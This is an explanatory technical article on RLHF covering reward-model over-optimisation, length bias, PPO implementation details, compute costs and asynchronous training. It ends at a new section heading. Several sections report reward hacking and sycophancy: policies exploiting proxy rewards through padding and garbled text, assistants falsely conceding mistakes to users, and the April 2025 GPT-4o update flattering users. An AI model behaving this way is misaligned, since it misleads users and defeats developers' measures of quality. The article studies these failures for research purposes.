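RLHF can fail because the reward is wrong or because the training algorithm is unstable. An unstable algorithm makes the reward swing or collapse, and better settings may fix it. If the reward is wrong, the score can keep rising while the outputs get worse, even when training runs perfectly. Best-of-n sampling shows that a wrong reward is enough to cause this decline. It picks the highest-scoring of n outputs and involves no training that could become unstable, so if quality falls as n grows, the fault must lie in the reward model.

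In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries improved and then got worse as they weakened the KL penalty, but each measurement required many human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a way to measure the effect with fewer human comparisons.

### A model in place of the human judges

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a substitute for people and called it the "gold" model. The experiment had four steps:

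1. A fine-tuned 1.2B policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons.
4. They optimised the policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

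The gold scores were shifted and scaled so that the starting policy averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked 10 answers, its top choice was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice out of 100 was about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice out of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model also makes mistakes. Results for single questions are erratic, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many questions.

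### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they used the formula from the 2020 summarisation project, which follows from a short argument. Suppose no two outputs have the same reward, and let $u$ be the probability that a random output scores lower than a given one. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that output by $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ draws could produce it and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n selects. For those outputs, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

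$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. It is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. Each doubling of a large $n$ adds only about 0.69 nats. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues describe the formula as an upper bound. For example, if a policy always writes the same answer, choosing among 16 copies changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

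### The two fitted laws

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gold score reaches 1 at 4 nats and returns to zero at 16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gold score reaches 1.36 at about 7 nats and returns to zero at about 55.

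The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They didn't test the formula for reinforcement learning in this way, and it can't hold at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in quality, so KL divergence is a poor measure of how much different methods have optimised. When quality was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

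### What moves the peak

As reward models grew, $\beta$ fell roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed. In the example above, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough to move the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raise the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, but the coefficients changed less smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

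The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The evidence is limited, since Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites those two results for the effect of policy size.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

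Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Among outputs with a proxy score of $c$, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{proxy} = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

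If the noise varies as much as the quality does, outputs with a proxy score of 2 have an average quality of only 1. Average quality still rises with the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to outputs unlike the proxy reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the model learns to score longer answers higher, and it keeps doing so after extra words stop helping.

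### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's benefit came from longer answers. They trained 7B models on three datasets: WebGPT's questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange with upvotes used as preferences, and RLCD, a set of conversations in which a model wrote both the better and the worse replies. They compared rewards before and after PPO among answers of similar length.

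They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length, $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ a target. Language models acting as judges compared the results with the supervised model's answers:

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
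| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to grow.

The judges may have favoured length too, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight supervised answers gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training on the length formula gave shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, that won more often. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model added detail instead.

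Tripling the KL penalty cut the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but the shorter answers beat the standard PPO answers only 45% of the time. The main problem was the reward model, whose scores on WebGPT correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the comparisons so that length no longer predicted the winner, the correlation disappeared. But accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the reward model had apparently learned little besides length.

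### Agreeable answers

In Gao's experiment, the gold model's labels were correct by definition. But people can prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give the wrong answer the higher score. One possible result is sycophancy, where a language model's answers win a user's approval at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer lowered a model's accuracy by up to 27%.

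To test whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness. They then used the features to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

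The researchers then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look up the facts also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more labels from similar people might not solve the problem.

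Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's opinion and repeated the user's mistakes during reinforcement learning, but some kinds of sycophancy decreased with best-of-n sampling. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) further weakens the case against human comparisons. In three preference datasets, the preferred replies were on average slightly more validating than the rejected ones, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

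### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's system prompt. The next day they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

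OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the new signal, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

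The update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The user trials also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if such trials look good.

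### KL penalties and ensembles

The standard defence is the KL penalty, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty's strength didn't change the gold score at a given divergence. A stronger penalty had the same effect as ending training sooner. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. To combine the scores cautiously, they used either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If four models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it 7, the lowest score is 2. The average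 is 3 and the variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance from the average gives 1.

Both methods eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human comparisons. Reward models that shared pretraining tended to make the same mistakes, so the researchers also built ensembles of five separately pretrained models. These worked better, but their members still shared errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

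The difference between the two studies probably comes from the labels. Coste's labelling errors were random, while human labels contain consistent biases that every reward model can learn. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a larger ensemble averages out independent errors but leaves any shared bias.

### Fresh labels and more labels

Earlier projects had kept the reward model up to date by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Four rounds would therefore add only twice as much as two. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

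*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea over four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was safest, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

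Gao and colleagues had not found a clear law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to support further optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit by about 0.69 nats, which is also how much $K$ increases when $n$ is doubled in best-of-n.

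They tested this with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The law fitted the peak gold scores closely. A formula with $\log M$ instead of its square root did about as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, without human labels or policy training.

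### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they train the policy directly on comparisons and have no separate reward model to exploit. The researchers trained models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries.

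As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With a weak constraint, the models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. Developers could not detect it from the usual training statistics either, because a model's accuracy at telling preferred summaries from rejected ones barely predicted the quality of the summaries it wrote.

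Rafailov and colleagues trace the fault to the loss, which very different policies can minimise. It depends only on how training has changed the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two answers in each comparison. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy could give each of them 50%, or it could give each almost nothing and put nearly everything on C, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to sequences absent from the data.

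*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern consistent across methods and model sizes. That is slightly too strong, because the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation, while the 1B models deteriorated almost immediately. This effect of size doesn't necessarily contradict Gao's finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO the policy's probabilities serve as the reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

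## Why the reinforcement learning stage was unstable and costly

The reinforcement learning stage can produce a bad policy even when the reward model is good. PPO alternates between having the policy write a batch of answers and training the policy on that batch. Stiennon and colleagues trained their 6.7B summariser in 2020 until it had written a million summaries, in about 3,900 batches of 256, so a small error in this loop could affect training thousands of times.

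### Writing and scoring the answers

The policy writes each answer until it produces an end token. The reward model computes a number at every token, but it is trained so that only the number at the end token is meaningful. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 summarisation project with open models and printed these numbers for one summary. Nearly all were negative, some as low as −7, while the end token's was 0.65. Code that reads the score a few tokens too early will train the policy on noise. An answer that hits the length limit has no end token and so no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of −1, as the 2019 code had done, which also pushes the policy to finish within the limit.

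Some fine-tuned models never learn to stop writing. Engineers pad short texts to a common length with tokens that the training loss ignores, and many reuse the end token for this. The loss then ignores the real end tokens too, so the model keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Long answers can also have other causes. Singhal and colleagues saw answers to Stack Exchange questions grow without bound during PPO, and attributed this to the length of the supervised model's answers.

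Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, found that a policy has to choose tokens by the same method in training and in use. Otherwise it can earn high rewards in training and still score badly in tests, especially in translation.

### Subtracting the penalty token by token

Next, the program compares the probability that the policy gave each token with the probability from the reference model. With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that wrote the answer, the reward at token $t$ is

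$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a token that training has made twice as likely costs about 0.035.

Comparing the policy with the reference model works only if a model gives the same token the same probability each time. Dropout, a common training technique, prevents this by switching off a random part of the network on every pass. With dropout on, the policy appears to differ from the reference model even before training has changed it, and Ramamurthy and colleagues found that the training loss often diverged. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off throughout.

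The log-ratios also give a running estimate of the KL divergence, and a rapid rise is one of the most useful warnings during training.

### Estimating which tokens helped

So far, almost the whole reward arrives at the end. To spread it over the answer, PPO uses the value network's predictions of the reward still to come. The advantage of a token is how much better things went than the network predicted. With $V_t$ for the prediction just before token $t$, and zero for the prediction after the last token, the usual estimate is

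$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the value network's prediction error at a single token, and $\hat{A}_t$ adds up that error and the later ones with shrinking weights. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less, but most RLHF work sets it to 1. $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the value network.

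Suppose a three-token answer scores 2.0 and the penalties are 0.02, 0 and 0.05, so the rewards are −0.02, 0 and 1.95. The value network predicted 1.0 before the first token, 1.2 before the second and 0.8 before the third:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise $\delta_t$ | 0.18 | −0.40 | 1.15 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.18 | −0.40 | 1.15 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
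| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1.15 |

The value network's prediction fell after the second token, suggesting that the token was a mistake. With $\lambda = 0$, the update relies on this drop and makes the token less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, it relies on the final score, which was higher than predicted, and makes all three tokens more likely. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore exposes the update to more of the value network's errors, while raising it adds more random variation from the sampled response. Stiennon and colleagues chose 0.95.

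A new value network predicts rewards poorly, so early updates can push the policy in nearly random directions. When this happens, the value loss (the squared gap between predicted and actual rewards) is high while the policy is already changing. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports steadier training when the value network was trained first and the policy was held fixed until the value predictions were good.

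### The clipped update

PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Sampling is slow, so the program uses each batch several times, usually four. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and PPO corrects for this with the ratio of new to old probability:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

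Training maximises $L$, usually with $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token had a probability of 10%, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 12% for a good token and decreases below 8% for a bad one. Because the objective takes the minimum, it still corrects tokens that have moved the wrong way, such as a good token whose probability has fallen to 5%.

The clip limits only the changes made on one batch. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the ratio starts again at 1, and ten consecutive 20% increases would multiply a token's probability by more than six. The KL penalty limits the total distance, and PPO on text needs both. The ratio is also useful for checking the code, because it should equal 1 for every token on the first pass over a batch. If it doesn't, something such as dropout has made the probabilities inconsistent.

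### Four networks in memory

PPO needs a policy, a value network, a reward model and a reference model. Training a network takes far more memory than running it. According to *ZeRO* (2019), which describes a way to divide that memory among many processors, training with the standard optimiser, Adam, uses 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
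- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each update

A frozen network needs only the first 2 bytes. If every network has 7 billion parameters, each trained one takes 112 GB and each frozen one 14 GB:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |

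These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while it computes. Even without them, PPO needs at least four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, compared with two for the other methods. Most of the difference comes from the value network.

Stiennon and colleagues used equal-sized networks, but others found ways to save memory. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) paired policies of up to 66B parameters with a 350-million-parameter reward model. If the value network were that small too, the 7B total would fall to about 132 GB. For their 6.9B model, Huang and colleagues moved the two frozen networks into the computer's ordinary memory. Singhal and colleagues stored their networks at low precision and trained only a small set of added parameters, which let them run PPO on two GPUs.

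### Cheap for OpenAI, hard for everyone else

OpenAI spent 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for its 6.7B summariser, or nearly 28 seconds of GPU time per summary. Singhal's runs took 32 GPU-hours each, or about 9 seconds per answer. The comparison is rough because the hardware and settings differ, but most of the gap in total GPU time arises because OpenAI's model generated one million outputs, compared with fewer than 13,000 in each of Singhal's runs.

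Ouyang and colleagues report the computation used to train InstructGPT in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning of the 175B model took 4.9, and PPO with pretraining text mixed in took 60. The reinforcement learning stage therefore used 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but only 1.6% as much as pretraining. These figures cover single runs, but Ouyang and colleagues say that the whole project, including data collection and experimental runs, also cost a fraction of what was spent on GPT-3.

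The computation for RLHF was a minor expense for a company that could pretrain GPT-3. Other groups often started from a model that somebody else had pretrained, so for them PPO could be the largest computing job in the project. Yao and colleagues timed the three stages for a 13B model on eight GPUs. Supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours, the small reward model 15 minutes, and PPO 10.8 hours. They priced the PPO stage on better, rented GPUs at about $290 for this model and $5,120 for a 175B model on 64 GPUs. These prices assume one pass through 132,000 prompts with answers of 256 tokens, on software that its makers were promoting. Even so, they are low enough to suggest that the cost of a single successful run was not the main obstacle.

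Reinforcement learning made the engineering harder. *ReaL* (2024) counts six operations in each PPO iteration. The policy generates text, three networks process it, and then the policy and the value network are trained. Generation and training suit different arrangements of the same processors, so software that is fast at one can be very slow at the other. Yao and colleagues say that existing systems often achieved less than 5% of what the machines could do. Zheng and colleagues thought that the cost of trial and error deterred many researchers from trying this stage.

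### Why generation takes most of the time

In the setup that Yao and colleagues describe, generation accounts for only about 20% of the arithmetic but can take most of the time. To generate one token, a GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory. For a 7B model, that is 14 GB, which takes 7 milliseconds to read at two terabytes per second. Each token depends on the previous ones, so a 256-token answer needs 256 successive reads, which take 1.8 seconds. Training needs only a few reads because it already has the complete text and processes all its tokens together. Generating many answers at once lets them share each read, but the GPU's memory limits how many it can handle.

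*RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68% of the time in RLHF. The share grows with the length of the answers. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for code and 91% for mathematics when models could write up to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower shares for a 32B model, 49% with answer lengths copied from real traffic on a Microsoft cloud service and 58% with longer answers.

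Uneven answer lengths waste more time. If most answers in a batch finish within a minute and one takes ten, the processors that finished early sit idle for at least nine minutes before training can start.

### What the replications found

Three groups tested how much the details of this loop matter. Ramamurthy and colleagues worked with small models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and T5 with 220 million, on seven tasks with automatic rewards. In one task, the model continued a film review as positively as possible, and a classifier scored the result from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to another language model, so lower usually means more natural:

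| Training | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| PPO without a discount (γ = 1) | 0.651 | 41.0 |

Removing the KL penalty had the biggest effect. The discount factor mattered more than one might expect. At 0.95, the usual value in these experiments, a token 20 places before the end gets credit for only about a third of the final reward. This apparently kept the policy from distorting the openings of its answers. OpenAI trained its summarisation models without a discount, so the best value probably depends on the task.

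The researchers suspected that PPO was unstable because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, far more options than most reinforcement learning algorithms were designed for. They proposed NLPO, a version of PPO that rules out unlikely tokens. It generally did better than PPO across the seven tasks, but on the film reviews it scored only slightly higher, 0.611 against 0.602, so vocabulary size can hardly be the main problem there.

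Starting from a supervised model helped more. On two tasks that the pretrained model could barely do, writing a sentence from a list of concepts and describing a table, PPO without supervised training learned to repeat parts of the input. The KL penalty made this worse by holding the policy close to a model that wrote nonsense. PPO after supervised training beat supervised training alone by the automatic measures on all five tasks that people also judged, but the human raters disagreed with the measures on two of them, probably because the policy had learned to exploit the measures.

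Zheng and colleagues worked at a more realistic scale, with 7B models and reward models trained on human comparisons. They first ran plain PPO. The training loss settled and the reward rose, as they should, but neither human raters nor GPT-4 judged the answers better. The policy had found patterns that the reward model overrated. The problem was visible in three other measurements: KL divergence rose, answers grew longer, and perplexity fell because the policy kept writing the same predictable kind of text.

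They then tested the common remedies separately:

- **Rescaling the reward** by its standard deviation made no difference.
- **Clipping the reward** to a narrow range kept training steady for a while, but KL divergence and answer length kept climbing, so a longer run would probably have collapsed too.
- **A KL penalty on each token**, with a coefficient of 0.05, gave lasting stability.
- **A bonus for varied output** also worked, but only with carefully chosen settings, and it had no clear advantage over the KL penalty.
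- **Starting without supervised fine-tuning** badly damaged the model's command of language.

The resulting recipe, PPO-max, ran stably for 10,000 steps. On harmlessness questions in English, people preferred the PPO-max model's answers 62% of the time, preferred the supervised model's 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. The researchers admit that they aimed for stability more than quality, and they ran most of the tests on a subset of their Chinese data.

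Huang and colleagues came closest to repeating a published result. They trained 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B models on the Reddit summaries, each with four random seeds. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage. Larger models did better, as in OpenAI's 2020 results. As the judge, GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the human-written ones almost 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

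Two of the 1B runs failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One policy began leaving out the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet both runs earned a higher penalised reward than the successful ones, so PPO had succeeded in optimising its objective. The more likely cause was the 1B reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the larger reward models agreed on more than 70%.

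Much of what researchers called PPO's instability, including Zheng's collapsed policies, was over-optimisation of a flawed reward, which a better reinforcement learning algorithm would not have removed. Other failures came from the reinforcement learning stage itself, such as those caused by dropout and a poorly trained value network.

Papers list many settings for PPO but give limited evidence for particular ones. Huang and colleagues describe more than 20 details, but the only PPO detail they tested by training with and without it was reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch. Whitening made summaries shorter and less popular with the judge, but the difference in preference disappeared among summaries of similar length. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes another open RLHF library, lists 11 measures for stabilising PPO without reporting how much each one helps. Results conflict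 too. Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical, whereas Anthropic had used a coefficient of 0.001 in 2022 and noticed little effect. Singhal and colleagues found that the KL coefficient and the batch size mattered most. Settings probably compensate for each other, so a team with new data or a new model had to search for good settings again.

### Training on stale answers

By late 2026, reinforcement learning could take more GPU-hours than pretraining. According to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, it took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025. It took more than 1.7 times as many for Reflection AI's Beam, from October 2026, and an estimated four times as many for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November. Counting operations, as was done for InstructGPT, would give lower ratios, because sampling keeps GPUs busy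 without doing much arithmetic. Lambert calls reinforcement learning at the leading companies "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem".

Simpler algorithms such as GRPO have removed the value network, and programs now check many of the answers, but the policy still has to generate them. Many systems now run asynchronously to avoid waiting for the slowest answers. Some GPUs generate answers continuously while others train the policy, and the generating GPUs receive updated parameters at intervals. A long answer may therefore come from a policy that is several updates old.

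PPO's ratio can in principle correct for old data, but the correction becomes erratic over a long answer. If the new policy gives each token a probability just 1% higher than the old one did, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. One such answer would outweigh the rest of the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies these large ratios as a source of noise in the gradient. *ReFlow* (2026) describes the resulting "staleness dilemma", in which a small delay still leaves the system waiting for the slowest answers, while a large one makes training unstable.

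Discarding old answers may leave the policy training mainly on easy problems. Hard problems tend to need long answers, which take longest to generate, so *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that a strict age limit may discard the hard problems first. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* surveyed 16 open libraries and found approaches ranging from dropping old samples to correcting for their age.

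The way a system sends out prompts can disrupt training. DeepSeek uses asynchronous sampling for nearly all its reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two failed designs. In the first, the system sent out a full new batch of prompts after each training step, and the training measurements fluctuated sharply. In the second, it sent out a new prompt whenever all the answers to an earlier one were finished, and slow answers delayed the whole process. The company now keeps the number of unfinished answers close to a fixed limit.

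### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

The other problem arises even when the parameters are up to date. Most systems generate answers with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. Both programs load the same parameters but give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the programs rounding numbers differently and adding them in a different order. The effect is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change which ones it goes through.

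In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had already found that storing parameters at higher precision, which reduces rounding error, improved reinforcement learning. PPO depends on having the correct probability with which the policy chose each token, and rounding, like dropout, makes that probability wrong.

The gap is small on average but extreme in the worst cases. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens that had a probability of 1 in the generating program and 0 in the training program. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces many collapses to a few such tokens, sometimes just one. In a typical case, the policy sampled a token with a probability above 40%, but the training program gave it about 1%. The two programs differed by only around 0.1 percentage points on the other tokens in the same answer. Batches with more of these mismatched tokens coincided with surges in the gradient and increasingly random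 output. Filtering out the affected samples kept the bad data out of training, while other remedies only delayed the collapse by a few steps.

A gentler correction, truncated importance sampling, keeps the token but changes its weight. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it stabilised training even when the generating program used much lower precision to save time. The method multiplies each token's update by

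$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; C\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{train}}$ and $\pi_{\text{infer}}$ are the probabilities from the training and generating programs, and $C$ is a cap. A token that the policy sampled at 40% and the training program rates at 1% then counts for a fortieth of its normal weight. In the opposite case the ratio would be 40, and a cap of 2 keeps that token from dominating the update.

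Correcting each token separately avoids the huge products that long answers create, but the correction is incomplete because it adjusts only the probability of each token given the text before it, not the probability of that text. If the generating program produced an unlikely word early in an answer, the rest of the answer continues from a passage that the training program would rarely have produced, and the weights on later tokens don't account for this.

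## Methods that removed the reinforcement learning stage, 2022–2023

Problems with PPO led several groups to look for alternatives, and between May 2022 and May 2023 they removed the reinforcement learning stage part by part. Quark and RAFT dropped policy gradients and the value network but still generated and scored new outputs during training. RRHF and SLiC-HF generated and scored outputs before training instead. DPO also removed the separate reward model, leaving only the policy, a reference model and a set of human comparisons.

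### Training on sorted or selected outputs

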